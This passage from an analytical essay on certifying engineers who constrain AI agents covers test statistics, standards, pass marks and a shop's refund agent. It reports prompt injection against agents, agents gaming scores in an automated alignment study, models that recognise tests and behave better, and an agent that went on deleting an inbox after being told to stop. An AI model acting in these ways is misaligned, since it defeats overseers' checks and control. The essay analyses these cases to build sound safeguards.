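The lasting part of this knowledge is worth examining, as the statistics of testing show. If a tester tries an instruction on 300 independent emails and the model obeys every time, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row would be less than 5%. But with 2,000 emails a day, a 1% failure rate would mean 20 failures daily. She would need about 6,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one failure a day. This calculation applies to any model, as long as the test emails resemble the real ones, but an attacker will try to send emails unlike those tested.

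The ageing part of this knowledge can go out of date within months. *Agent Harness Engineering* describes resets that became dead code about six months after they were written. It also explains that companies now train models inside particular harnesses, so changing how a tool works can make an agent perform worse for no obvious reason. By contrast, TopClass LMS, a software vendor citing the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, reports that most associations update each section of an exam every three to seven years.

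Certification should still cover knowledge that goes out of date. An engineer who understands least privilege perfectly may still miss a new optional field in a payment company's tool. Short updates at certificate renewal would suit this knowledge better than the main examination.

### Two existing frameworks

The IEEE Computer Society's *Guide to the Software Engineering Body of Knowledge v4.0* (SWEBOK) already sets out the generally accepted knowledge that software engineers should have, and is meant to support certifications and curricula. The society released the current edition, version 4.0a, with minor revisions in September 2025. This edition has 18 knowledge areas, some of them new in version 4, such as software architecture and operations.

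SWEBOK is slow to add new topics because they need consensus first. DevOps got its name in 2009, and IEEE lists the integration of DevOps into several areas among the changes in version 4, released in 2024. At that pace, SWEBOK would add harness engineering around 2040.

The NICE framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains for cybersecurity, is organised around jobs instead of subjects. Prebil (2024), a workforce analyst for the framework, explains that work roles consist of tasks, and each task requires certain knowledge and skills. Separate "competency areas" group knowledge and skills for learners. On its *NICE Framework* page, NIST keeps these lists separate from the document that defines the overall structure, so it can revise them without changing the structure. It released new versions of the lists in March and December 2025, and the latest,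 *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), in April 2026.

In June 2025 NIST published a proposed competency area for AI security, which it describes as foundational knowledge about where AI and cybersecurity meet. This helps learners more than it helps people trying to establish a profession, because a competency area doesn't define a job.

Constraint engineers could use both approaches. SWEBOK already covers testing, security and operations, so they could extend it with hazard analysis and human factors instead of writing a new body of knowledge. For knowledge of particular AI models and tools, they would do better to copy NICE and publish dated lists that they can update several times a year.

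### The "agentic engineer"

The most detailed recent proposals come from one author, Mamdouh Alenezi of the Saudi Data and AI Authority. His "agentic engineer" directs AI agents that build and run software, a broader job than constraining them. *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* (Alenezi, April 2026) reviews 23 studies and proposes four core competencies: stating intent, verifying results, coordinating several agents and exercising accountable judgement.

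In June, *From Determinism to Delegation* (Alenezi, 2026) compared this engineer with a traditional one on fourteen points and sorted the work into seven levels of responsibility. The junior and middle levels include configuring databases and tuning models. Permission limits and approval gates appear in the comparison but not in the seven levels, so the levels would be a poor guide to a constraint engineer's career.

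The June paper also makes testable predictions, including that the line between software engineers and agentic engineers will partly disappear, and that evaluating agents and keeping them reliable will become a named specialism with its own roles. Both could come true, but only the second favours a separate profession. The paper also points out that an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 20 dependent steps only 36% of the time, if failures are independent. It calls this an upper bound because errors are often correlated, but correlation can also raise the figure. If the same awkward emails cause most of the failures, the agent will handle the others successfully more often than the formula predicts.

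*Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) turns the idea into a four-year degree. First-year students use AI as a tutor and do most assessed work without it. In the second year they write specifications and look for faults teachers have planted in AI output. In the third year they supervise an agent on multi-step tasks, and in the final year they run teams of agents. Students get more powerful agents only after showing they can check the weaker ones. Planted faults are a good idea for constraint engineers, since the teacher knows the right answer. Alenezi also cites a trial in which experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools but believed they were about 20% faster, which is a good reason not to let students assess themselves.

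The three papers offer proposals, and none surveys what engineers do in a working week, so they could supply the first draft of a task list but couldn't replace a job-task analysis. Alenezi says that nobody has validated the fourteen-point comparison and that no university has yet tried and evaluated the curriculum as a whole. He sorted the curriculum's sources by himself, and some of them are his own preprints.

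### If better models make constraints redundant

Defining this work may have little point if better models will soon make it unnecessary. The resets for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are a fair example, and others will follow. In the invented survey, if maintenance's frequency rating fell from 5 to 2, its weight would drop from 33% to 17%, and a course based on the old figure would waste a lot of students' time.

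*Agent Harness Engineering* argues instead that harnesses "don't shrink, they move". As models improve, people give them harder tasks, and the models fail in new ways. This is one practitioner's observation about coding agents, but the same would probably happen at the shop. If the agent stopped making mistakes with $60 kettles, the owner might raise its limit to $2,000 or let it pay suppliers. Each payment would need fewer approvals, but each mistake could cost more. Someone would still have to decide whether the evidence justified the higher limit. So the objection is right about workarounds such as the resets, but it is a weak argument against the whole occupation.

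### If AI does the work itself

AI could also take over the engineering, even if the constraints stay. The best recent evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers tested whether AI agents could correct alignment failures, where a model behaves against its developers' intentions. Chen, Wen and Kirchner published the results in August 2026 as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. A later version has a more cautious title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

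The researchers chose ten failures, including deception, flattery and prompt injection, which the refund agent faces too. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model and wrote a short paper explaining it. After a monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program then scored the result on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

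For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to devise a method. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

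The comparison gave the agents an advantage. The humans couldn't see results and try again, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a better score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported method, but the monitor was an AI model and may have missed some cheating, so the true rate could be higher.

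The study tested the training of models, not limits in a harness, so it doesn't directly show whether an agent could design the refund checks. But the experiment itself needed constraint engineering. People chose the benchmarks and banned certain training data. They used the operating system to block access to the unseen test, and made the scoring program refuse any code that the monitor hadn't approved. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour, in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods and humans refine what the agents find.

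Agents could also do much of a constraint engineer's testing. If someone has specified that no customer may receive more than $200 a day without approval, an agent can try thousands of emails and will probably find that a customer can exceed the limit with four separate refunds. But it can't learn from a benchmark that the limit should have applied to each customer rather than each refund.

Mistakes at that stage are harder to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that research by AI could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither humans nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The danger is greatest in work that people find hard to check, such as a hazard analysis for the humanitarian agency's intake agent. The analysis may leave out a kind of family that nobody thought of, and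 no test will fail as a result.

An accountable person would therefore still have to decide which outcomes are unacceptable, how much authority the agent gets and what evidence is enough to approve a constraint. That person would also have to accept the remaining risk. In maintenance, software could draft and test changes, but an agent shouldn't give final approval for changes to its own limits or those of a similar agent. During an incident, software could gather records and suggest a cause, while a person decides when to restart and what to tell the people who lost money.

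Most of those decisions are infrequent. If software took over routine testing and maintenance, the engineers would be left mostly with infrequent but consequential work, which multiplying frequency by consequence undervalues, and they would get less practice at it. Alenezi cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation for the related point that automating routine work makes supervisors' jobs harder, because they have to step in when the system fails in an unfamiliar way. Courses for constraint engineers would then need simulated incidents, much as pilots practise for engine failures that most will never have.

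## Writing the standards for specifying, testing and maintaining constraints

After a customer has collected $600 in four emails, the shop's owner will want to know whether her engineer did a bad job. A professional body can answer only by comparing the work with a rule that existed beforehand. A rule such as "Keep refunds within reasonable limits" is useless, because the engineer can reply that $200 per refund seemed reasonable. The body needs rules about what the engineer must write down, which tests she must run, what results are good enough and which later changes require her to test again.

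The standard must require things an engineer can do. She can't promise that nobody will ever trick the agent, but she can test split refunds before launch, and an outsider can check later whether she did. The standard must also set test results that rule out a launch. Otherwise, an engineer could run every required test, watch the agent overpay 40 customers and launch it anyway.

### What the engineer has to write down

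Liu recommends that institutions document the harness alongside the model and the application. The document should include the agent's loop, its tools, the permission rules, what the model reads, how long the system keeps records and which models it may call. Without it, he argues, investigators may know which model an institution used but not the conditions under which the model's outputs became actions. For the refund agent, the document might be three pages long and list every field the refund tool accepts.

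A list of settings can't serve as a specification, however, because it would show that the code compares each refund with $200 but not whether the owner wanted a limit on each refund or on each customer. Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, has described a record that would settle this, though she had government services in mind. According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, she wants the record of every grant of authority to name the person who gave it, the agent that holds it and the person or company the agent acts for. She also wants it to state the permitted acts and their limits, whether the agent may act alone or pass the authority on, and whether the grant is still valid.

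For the shop, that might read: "The owner allows the refund agent to return up to $200 per customer per day to the card that paid for the goods. A member of the support staff must approve anything above that. This permission ends on 31 January, and the agent may not pass it to another agent." Checking only the size of each refund would be a mistake, because the limit applies to a customer's total for the day.

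The engineer should also record what she left out. Liu would allow lighter controls for low-risk agents, but he wants institutions to document each omission as a risk they have accepted. The shop might decide not to check whether two accounts belong to the same person, so anyone with two accounts could get $400 a day. If the engineer has recorded that decision, a disciplinary board can tell it apart from an oversight.

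### Turning recommendations into tests

Liu also recommends approval gates for high-impact actions, and wants people to be able to interrupt and resume an agent and, where possible, reverse its changes. He suggests checking that an agent interrupted halfway through a task doesn't repeat destructive actions, lose track of what it has done or carry on without fresh permission. He cites an agent that kept deleting a security researcher's inbox after the researcher told it to stop. The stop instruction was only another message to the model. A stop control for the refund agent should cut off its access to the payment service, which works whatever the model does next.

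Reversing a refund is harder, because the shop may never get the money back once it has left. The engineer could instead hold each payment for 30 minutes before sending it, so that staff can still cancel. A draft standard for this agent might then contain these requirements:

| Requirement | Test | Result that blocks the launch |
|---|---|---|
| No customer gets more than $200 a day without approval | Single and split refunds just below, at and just above the limit | Any payment over the limit |
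| Money returns only to the card that paid | Other accounts placed in every field of the refund tool | Any payment to another account |
| An approval covers only the request that staff saw | A change to the amount or order after approval | Any payment that differs from the approved request |
| A stop halts payments, and a restart repeats none | An interruption at every step, including between payment and record | Any payment after the stop, or any duplicate |
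| Staff can cancel for 30 minutes | Cancellations throughout that period | Any cancelled payment that still goes out |

These tests check ordinary code, so the standard can require a perfect score. Liu's advice on sensitive actions needs more interpretation. He says that any sensitive action following untrusted input, such as an email, should be refused by a fixed rule or sent to a person for approval. Every refund starts with a customer's email, so if refunds count as sensitive, staff will have to approve all of them and the agent will save very little work. The standard has to define "sensitive", perhaps as any payment over the limit or to a new account.

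### How many clean runs are enough

The tests in the table cover the ways round a limit that somebody thought of. To look for others, the engineer can run the whole agent on thousands of realistic cases and compare the payment records with the specification. Suppose the standard requires 95% confidence that fewer than 1 run in 1,000 breaks a limit. As with the 300 test emails, a clean result must have at most a 5% chance if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. For *n* independent runs, that means:

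0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

She therefore needs 2,995 clean runs. But if the shop issues 50,000 refunds a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000 still allows 50 violations a month. Showing that there will be no more than about one a month would take nearly 150,000 clean runs, or three months' worth of real refunds. The threshold should therefore be based on the number of violations that the people affected can tolerate. Fifty overpaid customers a month might be a nuisance to the shop, but nobody should accept the agency's intake agent wrongly removing 50 families a month.

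A strict threshold also fails some good agents. An agent that breaks a limit only once in 10,000 runs, ten times better than required, still has about a one in four chance of at least one violation in 2,995 runs. The standard could allow one violation in a larger batch of about 4,740 runs, which supports the same claim. But the engineer has to choose the batch size before she starts. If an agent's true rate is 1 in 1,000 and she keeps running new batches of 2,995 until one has no violations, she has a better than even chance of getting a pass within 14 batches. The standard should require her to report every batch, including the failed ones.

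The runs also have to be independent. If she writes 100 emails and runs each 30 times, she has 3,000 runs but perhaps only 100 independent cases. If the agent's failures depend entirely on the wording of the email, 100 cases without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 3%.

It also matters whether reliability is measured per step or per run, because small errors accumulate over a long task. Liu calculates that an agent that is 99% reliable at each step has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Over the refund agent's maximum of ten steps, the figure is about 90%, so if every case took ten steps, some 4,800 of the month's 50,000 would contain an error. Most of those errors wouldn't break a limit. The agent might look up the wrong order, notice and try again. Still, a vendor's claim of 99% reliability means little until the buyer knows whether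 it refers to steps or whole runs.

Like Alenezi's figure for 20 steps, these figures assume that steps fail independently. Liu says that correlated errors make reliability fall faster, but if the average error rate per step stayed the same, more runs would finish without an error than if the errors were independent.

### Why a good test result may not hold

A fraudster who finds an email that the tests missed can send it every day. Liu reports that in the InjecAgent benchmark, attacks on the same GPT-4 agent succeeded almost twice as often when testers reinforced them with a "hacking prompt". The failure rate therefore depended heavily on how hard the attackers tried. Attack success rates also varied widely with the agent's tools and the attacker's target in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 629 security test cases.

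A standard can't credibly set a failure rate for attacks that nobody has invented yet. It can instead specify the amount of testing, such as two testers working for five days with full knowledge of the agent's instructions. It can also require code that blocks the worst outcomes, so that an attacker can't, for example, transfer money just by persuading the model.

Model updates are a simpler problem. The 2,995 runs tested one model in one harness, and a vendor's replacement model may do better or worse. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model, as the WildClawBench scores showed, so Liu wants institutions to evaluate the two together. The shop's back-up model would then need its own runs, even if it handles only a few refunds a year.

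The third weakness is that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in service. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during tests that it was probably being tested. Signs of a test email include customers called Jane Doe, orders with no history, and an unusually high number of cracked kettles. Running more tests doesn't help, because it only measures behaviour under test more precisely. Engineers can replay real cases with the names changed and compare the results with records from the live agent. If the agent breaks limits more often in service than the tests allowed for, the live record should count for more than the test results.

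### Changes that force a retest

Standards often call for new tests after "significant" changes. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, asks for independent audits at least once every 12 months and further assessments after significant changes. That wording is a reasonable start for auditors but relies heavily on the engineer's judgement. If the payment company adds an optional field to the refund tool, the engineer may not realise the change is significant until a stranger's account number appears in that field.

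A stricter rule would require retesting after any change to the model, the tools and their fields, the written instructions, the code that checks payments, or the limits. A new model or tool would require the full batch of tests. Raising the limit to $300 for December would require new boundary tests and a check that the written policy and the code match.

The list should include components that other people maintain. In March 2026 an attacker took over a maintainer's account for axios, a JavaScript package with about 100 million downloads a week. According to Liu, the malicious releases added a dependency that installed a trojan and left the package's own source unchanged. An engineer who retested only after changing her own code could have missed it. Engineers should therefore pin the version of every component and treat a new version as a change that requires retesting.

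Some changes arrive without notice, so the standard should also set an expiry date for evidence. Incidents should trigger retests too. In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies want operators to confirm that monitoring, logging, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting an agent.

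Frequent retesting is affordable for refunds, because a program can check the payment records. At ten cents a run, the full batch of 2,995 runs would cost about $300. If a caseworker needed five minutes to judge each decision by the humanitarian agency's intake agent, the same batch would take about 250 hours, and the agency couldn't repeat that after every edit to the instructions. For such agents, a standard might require a smaller batch and a person's approval for every serious decision. Liu already recommends such approval for anything that affects a beneficiary's status.

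### What functional safety offers

Engineers in other industries have worked with numerical targets for decades. Functional safety is the engineering of systems that keep equipment from causing harm when something fails, such as a controller that closes a valve when pressure rises too high. Its basic standard, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels and sets different numerical targets for functions needed at most once a year and those needed more often.

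| Safety integrity level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failure when needed | Needed more often: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours |

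The refund limit operates all day, so the right-hand column applies. Fifty violations a month is about one every 15 hours, whereas level 1, the least demanding, allows at most one in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The shop would issue nearly 7 million refunds in that time, and showing by testing alone that the limit met the target would take about 20 million test runs without a violation. Nobody would expect a shop that sells kettles to meet a standard meant for pressure valves. But if an agent could injure people, end-to-end testing of its behaviour could not realistically show that it met even level 1.

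Manufacturers don't rely on such testing for hardware either. They know roughly how often a relay fails because thousands of identical relays have worn out in service, and they calculate the failure rate of a whole system from the failure rates of its parts. If each of two valves has a 1% chance of failing to close, and they fail independently, both will fail once in 10,000 times. IEC 61508 also requires engineers to allow for shared causes of failure, such as dirt in the same pipe. If a tenth of each valve's failures have a shared cause, both will fail about once in 900 times.

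This method transfers poorly to agents. A model doesn't wear out, and its failures depend on its training and on what people write to it. If the shop adds a second copy of the same model to review the first one's refunds, an email that leads one copy to make a mistake may well do the same to the other, so the two could share most of their failures. Using a different company's model as the reviewer would probably help, but nobody has the service records to estimate how much. In the four-email mistake, the check works correctly every time but the limit itself is wrong, so the mistake isn't a random fault.

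For design mistakes, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specification, review and testing that get stricter as the safety integrity level rises, rather than asking engineers to calculate a failure rate. Before changing a system, engineers must work out which parts of the safety case the change affects and redo those parts. These methods suit constraint engineers much better than failure-rate calculations do, because the part of the harness that enforces limits is ordinary software.

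International committees have begun to adapt functional safety to AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the joint committee for information technology, describes a report that covers AI inside a safety function, AI as a tool for designing one, and conventional safety functions that protect people from equipment under AI control. The $200 check most resembles the last of these. It works only if it doesn't depend on the model for its facts. If the model supplies the customer number that the code uses to add up the day's refunds, a hostile email might get the model to supply another customer's number, so the code should take the number from the order record.

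IEC 61508 also requires organisations to ensure that everyone with duties under the standard is competent to carry them out, and to document how they established this. The requirements are stricter when failure would have worse consequences or when the design is newer, as it is for most agents. The standard doesn't name a qualification, so employers decide what counts as competence, and some use individual certificates as evidence.

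### Standards for agents in late 2026

In the United States, NIST is the body most active on agents. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reported its launch in February. The first substantial results came in October, in documents that call AI "super intelligence", as a September executive order requires federal agencies to do.

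The key practices from NIST and the two security agencies are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents. They include giving agents only the access they need, stating the limits of each task and testing the controls by attacking them before use. Another is for engineers to assume that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes, which is a good principle for a refund tool with a spare account field. But some practices apply only "where possible", and senior leaders decide how much risk is acceptable, so it would be hard to show that anyone had failed to follow them.

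The practices also define a "control incident" more narrowly than a constraint engineer would need. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that actions resulting from prompt injection count as instructed, so they aren't the primary cause of such an incident. If the refund agent paid a stranger on its own initiative, that could be a control incident, but the same payment prompted by a hostile email would fall under ordinary cybersecurity. A standard for the engineer should cover both, because the shop loses the same money either way.

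*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a NIST post, covers how systems identify agents and decide what they may do. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the post's ten tenets treat each agent as a separate identity and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require records it can't alter. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet, and a practice guide is to follow. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that guidance on responding to incidents involving autonomous agents is still being planned.

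As of June 2026, none of the titles on ISO's long list of work by the international AI committee mentioned agents. Standards on logging and human oversight had reached final draft. Three documents on functional safety were committee drafts, and projects on red-teaming and reliability had barely begun. The committee has already published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard under which a company can seek certification for how it runs its AI work. The certificate covers the company's procedures, so a company could hold it even if its refund agent had the wrong limit.

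In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have a joint AI committee that cooperates with the international one and writes standards to support the AI Act. A product that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. For high-risk systems, the Act requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined beforehand, but it doesn't supply the numbers. An agent that decides who gets public benefits would probably count as high-risk, but the refund agent probably wouldn't.

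OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list is useful for planning attacks on an agent, but it is voluntary and has no pass mark. Eichholtzer drew on it when she advised governments to give agents their own time-limited credentials. In her assessment of government systems, a way to confirm that a particular action is within an agent's authority is still "to be built". The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, has set up a group to work on this. The group's first in-person meeting is planned for 30 November.

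Insurers have gone furthest towards testing finished agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, takes its inspiration from the laboratories that insurers once set up to test electrical appliances (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, combines attacks on the agent with an audit of the company behind it, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes the British standards body's part in those audits. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, the standard requires outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs at least every three months. An auditor can easily check that the tests happen on schedule, but this requirement doesn't limit how often the agent may fail.

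Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that certification involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks. If 5,000 independent attacks tested one limit and none succeeded, the tester could be 95% confident that such attacks succeed less than about once in 1,670 attempts. If the tester instead spread them evenly over 50 kinds of failure, each kind would get 100 attacks, and if none succeeded, the tester could only be 95% confident that the success rate for each kind was below about 3%.

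| Standard or scheme | Whom or what it addresses | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, NSA and CISA's key practices | Organisations, voluntarily | None for the agent's failures |
| NIST's identity tenets | Organisations and their identity systems, voluntarily | None |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that seek certification | None for the agent's failures |
| EU AI Act and its supporting standards | Companies and their high-risk products | The Act leaves test thresholds to the provider |
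| OWASP's Top 10 | Anyone who chooses to use it | None |
| AIUC-1 | The agent and the company behind it | A maximum interval between outside tests |
| IEC 61508 | Safety systems and the organisations responsible for them | Failure rates at four levels |

None of these directly binds individual engineers, though an employer or customer can write any of them into a contract. A professional body would have to turn them into duties for individual engineers. It probably shouldn't begin by setting one maximum failure rate for every agent, because the right figure depends on how many cases an agent handles and how much damage each failure causes. It could instead require engineers to calculate a maximum for each agent, record their reasoning before testing and report every test run. A board could then discipline an engineer who skipped the calculation or raised the maximum after seeing the results.

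## Examining and certifying individual engineers

An engineer with a duty to calculate a maximum failure rate must be able to do the calculation. The shop's owner can't judge this ability in a job interview, so she might look for a certificate from a body that has examined the candidate. Whether she should trust the certificate depends on how the body chose its questions and pass mark, and on whether candidates had to do any engineering.

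ISO/IEC 17024 is the international standard for bodies that certify people. Its third edition, which ISO (2026) published in March, defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results". By that definition, a competent engineer must be able to apply least privilege, not just explain it.

### What the certifying body has to do

The standard governs how the certifying body works but lets it decide the content of the examination, including the pass mark and whether to set a practical test. Under the draft that ISO (2025) circulated before publication, the body must write down which jobs the certificate covers, what competence they need and what candidates must have done beforehand. It must also show that the examination matches its job-task analysis. Experts must help develop the scheme, and no single interest may dominate. A board made up only of AI vendors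 would break that rule and would probably write an examination about the vendors' own products.

Many certifying bodies also sell courses, which gives them a reason to favour their own students. The draft forbids a body from requiring its own course if an equivalent exists, or from suggesting that taking the course makes certification easier. Whoever decides whether to grant a certificate can't have trained or examined the candidate. Examiners normally can't examine people they have taught. This ban lasted two years in the ISO (2012) edition and has no time limit in the draft, but both allow exceptions if the body can show that it controls the conflict of interest. A field as small as constraint engineering would need the exception, because the few people able to examine will often be the people who teach.

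The biggest addition in the new edition concerns certifying bodies that use AI, for instance to mark answers. Under the draft, they must check the results with experts, keep a person in charge of the process and tell candidates about the use of AI.

An accreditor can then assess the certifying body. IAS (2026), an American accreditor, stopped taking applications under the old edition on 1 September, and bodies it has already accredited have until 27 March 2029 to pass an assessment under the new one. Accreditation is worth having, but it mostly shows that a body follows proper procedures, and the body's examination can still be too easy.

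### Who may enter and what they answer

As an entry requirement, the board could ask for evidence of constraint work, such as a specification, a test report and a supervisor's confirmation that the candidate wrote them. A security engineer or tester who has set limits on agents could then enter. Requiring "three years as a constraint engineer" would be a poor alternative, since hardly anyone has the title.

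The founders of a new profession often certify themselves first. ISO's draft makes that difficult because nobody may receive a certificate before meeting all the requirements. The founders would have to take the examination too, and half of them could perhaps set the first one for the other half.

If the board writes a 60-question exam and reserves 15% of it for incidents, nine questions will be about incidents. A weak question would ask for the definition of least privilege. A better one would describe a customer who received $150 at 11.50 pm and asks for another $100 at 12.10 am, under a limit of $200 a day, and ask what the engineer should have specified. The answer is when a day begins and in which time zone. Even so, a candidate who recognises the right answer among four might not have thought of the problem at work.

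### Setting the pass mark

Certifying bodies often set pass marks by a method named after William Angoff, an American testing specialist who described it in 1971. A panel of judges first agrees on what a barely competent candidate is like. For constraint engineers, that might be someone who is only just safe to leave in charge of the refund limits. For each question, each judge then estimates the chance that this person would answer correctly. A question about testing $200.01 might get 90%, and one about restarting the agent after a crash 45%. If the average over all judges and questions is 68%, the pass mark on a 60-question paper is:

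0.68 × 60 = 40.8, rounded up to 41

A pass mark set by a panel of judges is less exact than it looks. If five judges' individual averages were 60%, 64%, 68%, 72% and 76%, the pass mark on a 60-question exam would be 41, but the standard error of the panel's average would be about 2.8 percentage points, or 1.7 questions. Another five judges could easily set the mark at 39 or 43.

Luck on the day matters more, because a candidate with a 68% chance on every question, exactly the person the judges had in mind, will score 41 or more only slightly over half the time. Lowering the pass mark to 37 would pass that candidate about 88% of the time, but it would also raise a weaker candidate's chance of passing from about 3% to 18%, assuming a 55% chance on each question. The board might accept that for engineers who work on kettle refunds, but it probably shouldn't for those who work on the humanitarian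 agency's intake agent.

A published pass mark is a poor guide to an exam's difficulty. The IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, explains in its *Certification FAQs* how it sets its pass marks. After a trial period and statistical analysis, a board of experts reviews each question and decides how many correct answers a candidate needs. The IAPP reports that number as a score of 300 on a scale from 100 to 500, and warns that 300 doesn't mean 60% of answers correct. It sets no minimum for individual sections, so a constraint engineer examined under the same rules could pass without knowing anything about incidents.

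### What a pass tells an employer

Suppose half the candidates are competent, and the examination passes 90% of them and 20% of the others. Out of 200 candidates, 90 competent people and 20 others would pass. The chance that someone with the certificate is competent is therefore:

90 / (90 + 20) ≈ 82%

That is a big improvement on picking a candidate at random, which would give the shop's owner a 50% chance. But the figure depends heavily on the share of candidates who are competent. If only one in five were, 36 competent people and 32 others would pass, so only about 53% of those certified would be competent. A fashionable new job title could easily attract such a pool of candidates, which is a good reason to have entry requirements.

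Retakes also weaken the certificate. If everyone may try three times and each attempt is independent, nearly all the competent candidates will eventually pass, but so will 49% of the others, and the share of certificate holders who are competent falls from 82% to 67%. Running new batches of tests on an agent until one comes out clean creates the same problem. The board could limit retakes or print the number of attempts on the certificate, though candidates would strongly object to having their attempts printed.

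All these rates are invented. Measuring them for a real examination would require another way to tell which candidates were competent.

### The credentials on sale in 2026

Several organisations already sell AI credentials to individuals. None is specifically for constraint engineers, but these four come from well-known issuers or have "agent" in the title:

| Credential | Examination | Experience required | Staying certified | Does it test building constraints? |
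|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP, from the IAPP | 100 multiple-choice questions in 165 minutes | None | Continuing education or a retest, plus a fee or membership | No, knowledge of governance |
| AAISM, from ISACA | 90 multiple-choice questions in 150 minutes | An active CISM or CISSP, two security certifications | 10 hours of AI education a year | No, though it covers the design of controls |
| SecAI+, from CompTIA | Up to 60 questions in 60 minutes, some of them practical | None, but CompTIA recommends 3–4 years in IT | The examination retires about three years after launch | Perhaps a little, in short tasks |
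| AIAM, from CertiProf | 40 multiple-choice questions in 60 minutes | None | Renewal every year | No, knowledge of management |

AAISM looks like the closest certification on paper. ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, lists 22 tasks for it, including designing and reviewing AI security controls, testing AI systems and containing incidents. But the exam is entirely multiple choice. One sample question in ISACA's *Free AAISM Practice Quiz* is about which AI capability is most effective for keeping a business running in real time, and the explanations favour automatic failover over alerts that wait for a person. A candidate could answer correctly without ever having built a failover system. The exam lasts 150 minutes, according to *Advanced in AI Security Management™*, a course page from the training provider Digicomp.

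An employer may learn more from AAISM's entry requirement than from its examination. ISACA's *How to get AAISM certified* requires an active CISM, ISACA's certification for security managers, or an active CISSP, which comes from ISC2, an association of security professionals. The CISSP normally takes five years of paid security work, so it is evidence of experience, though only in general security.

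CompTIA's *SecAI+*, launched in February 2026, is the only one of the four with performance-based questions, in which candidates carry out a task. Securing AI systems accounts for 40% of the marks. But candidates have an hour to answer up to 60 questions, and about a minute per question is too little time to find and repair the flaw in the shop's daily limit.

The low end of the market is much weaker. The AIAM certificate is for people who manage AI agents and requires no technical experience. Certiprof's *AI Agent Manager Professional Certification (AIAM™)* lists a price of $200 an attempt and a pass mark of "80% — 28 correct answers out of 40", but 28 out of 40 is 70%, and 80% would be 32. The same sales page carries a notice that AI generated the description and that someone reviewed it for accuracy. If the real pass mark is 28 and each question has four options, a candidate who knows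 24 answers and guesses the other 16 will, on average, score exactly 28.

Other credentials cover related subjects. IEEE, the engineering association, runs an AI ethics programme called CertifAIEd. NVIDIA offers a professional certificate for people who build agents, and 5% of the examination covers human oversight.

It is hard to tell how many people hold these certifications. The IAPP's figure of more than 41,000 covers all its certifications, most of which are about privacy. ISACA counts more than 48,000 holders of CISM but gives no figure for AAISM. CertiProf advertises "12,000+ professionals certified" without saying in what.

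### Safety engineers and reactor operators

Engineers have been able to earn individual certificates in functional safety for many years. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, certifies engineers who have several years of experience, attend a course and pass an examination. The course and examination cover standards such as IEC 61508, and the experience requirement substitutes for a test of judgement. This works tolerably in an industry where experienced engineers have worked under supervision on similar systems, but a constraint engineer with three years' experience might have worked alone and repeated the same mistake throughout.

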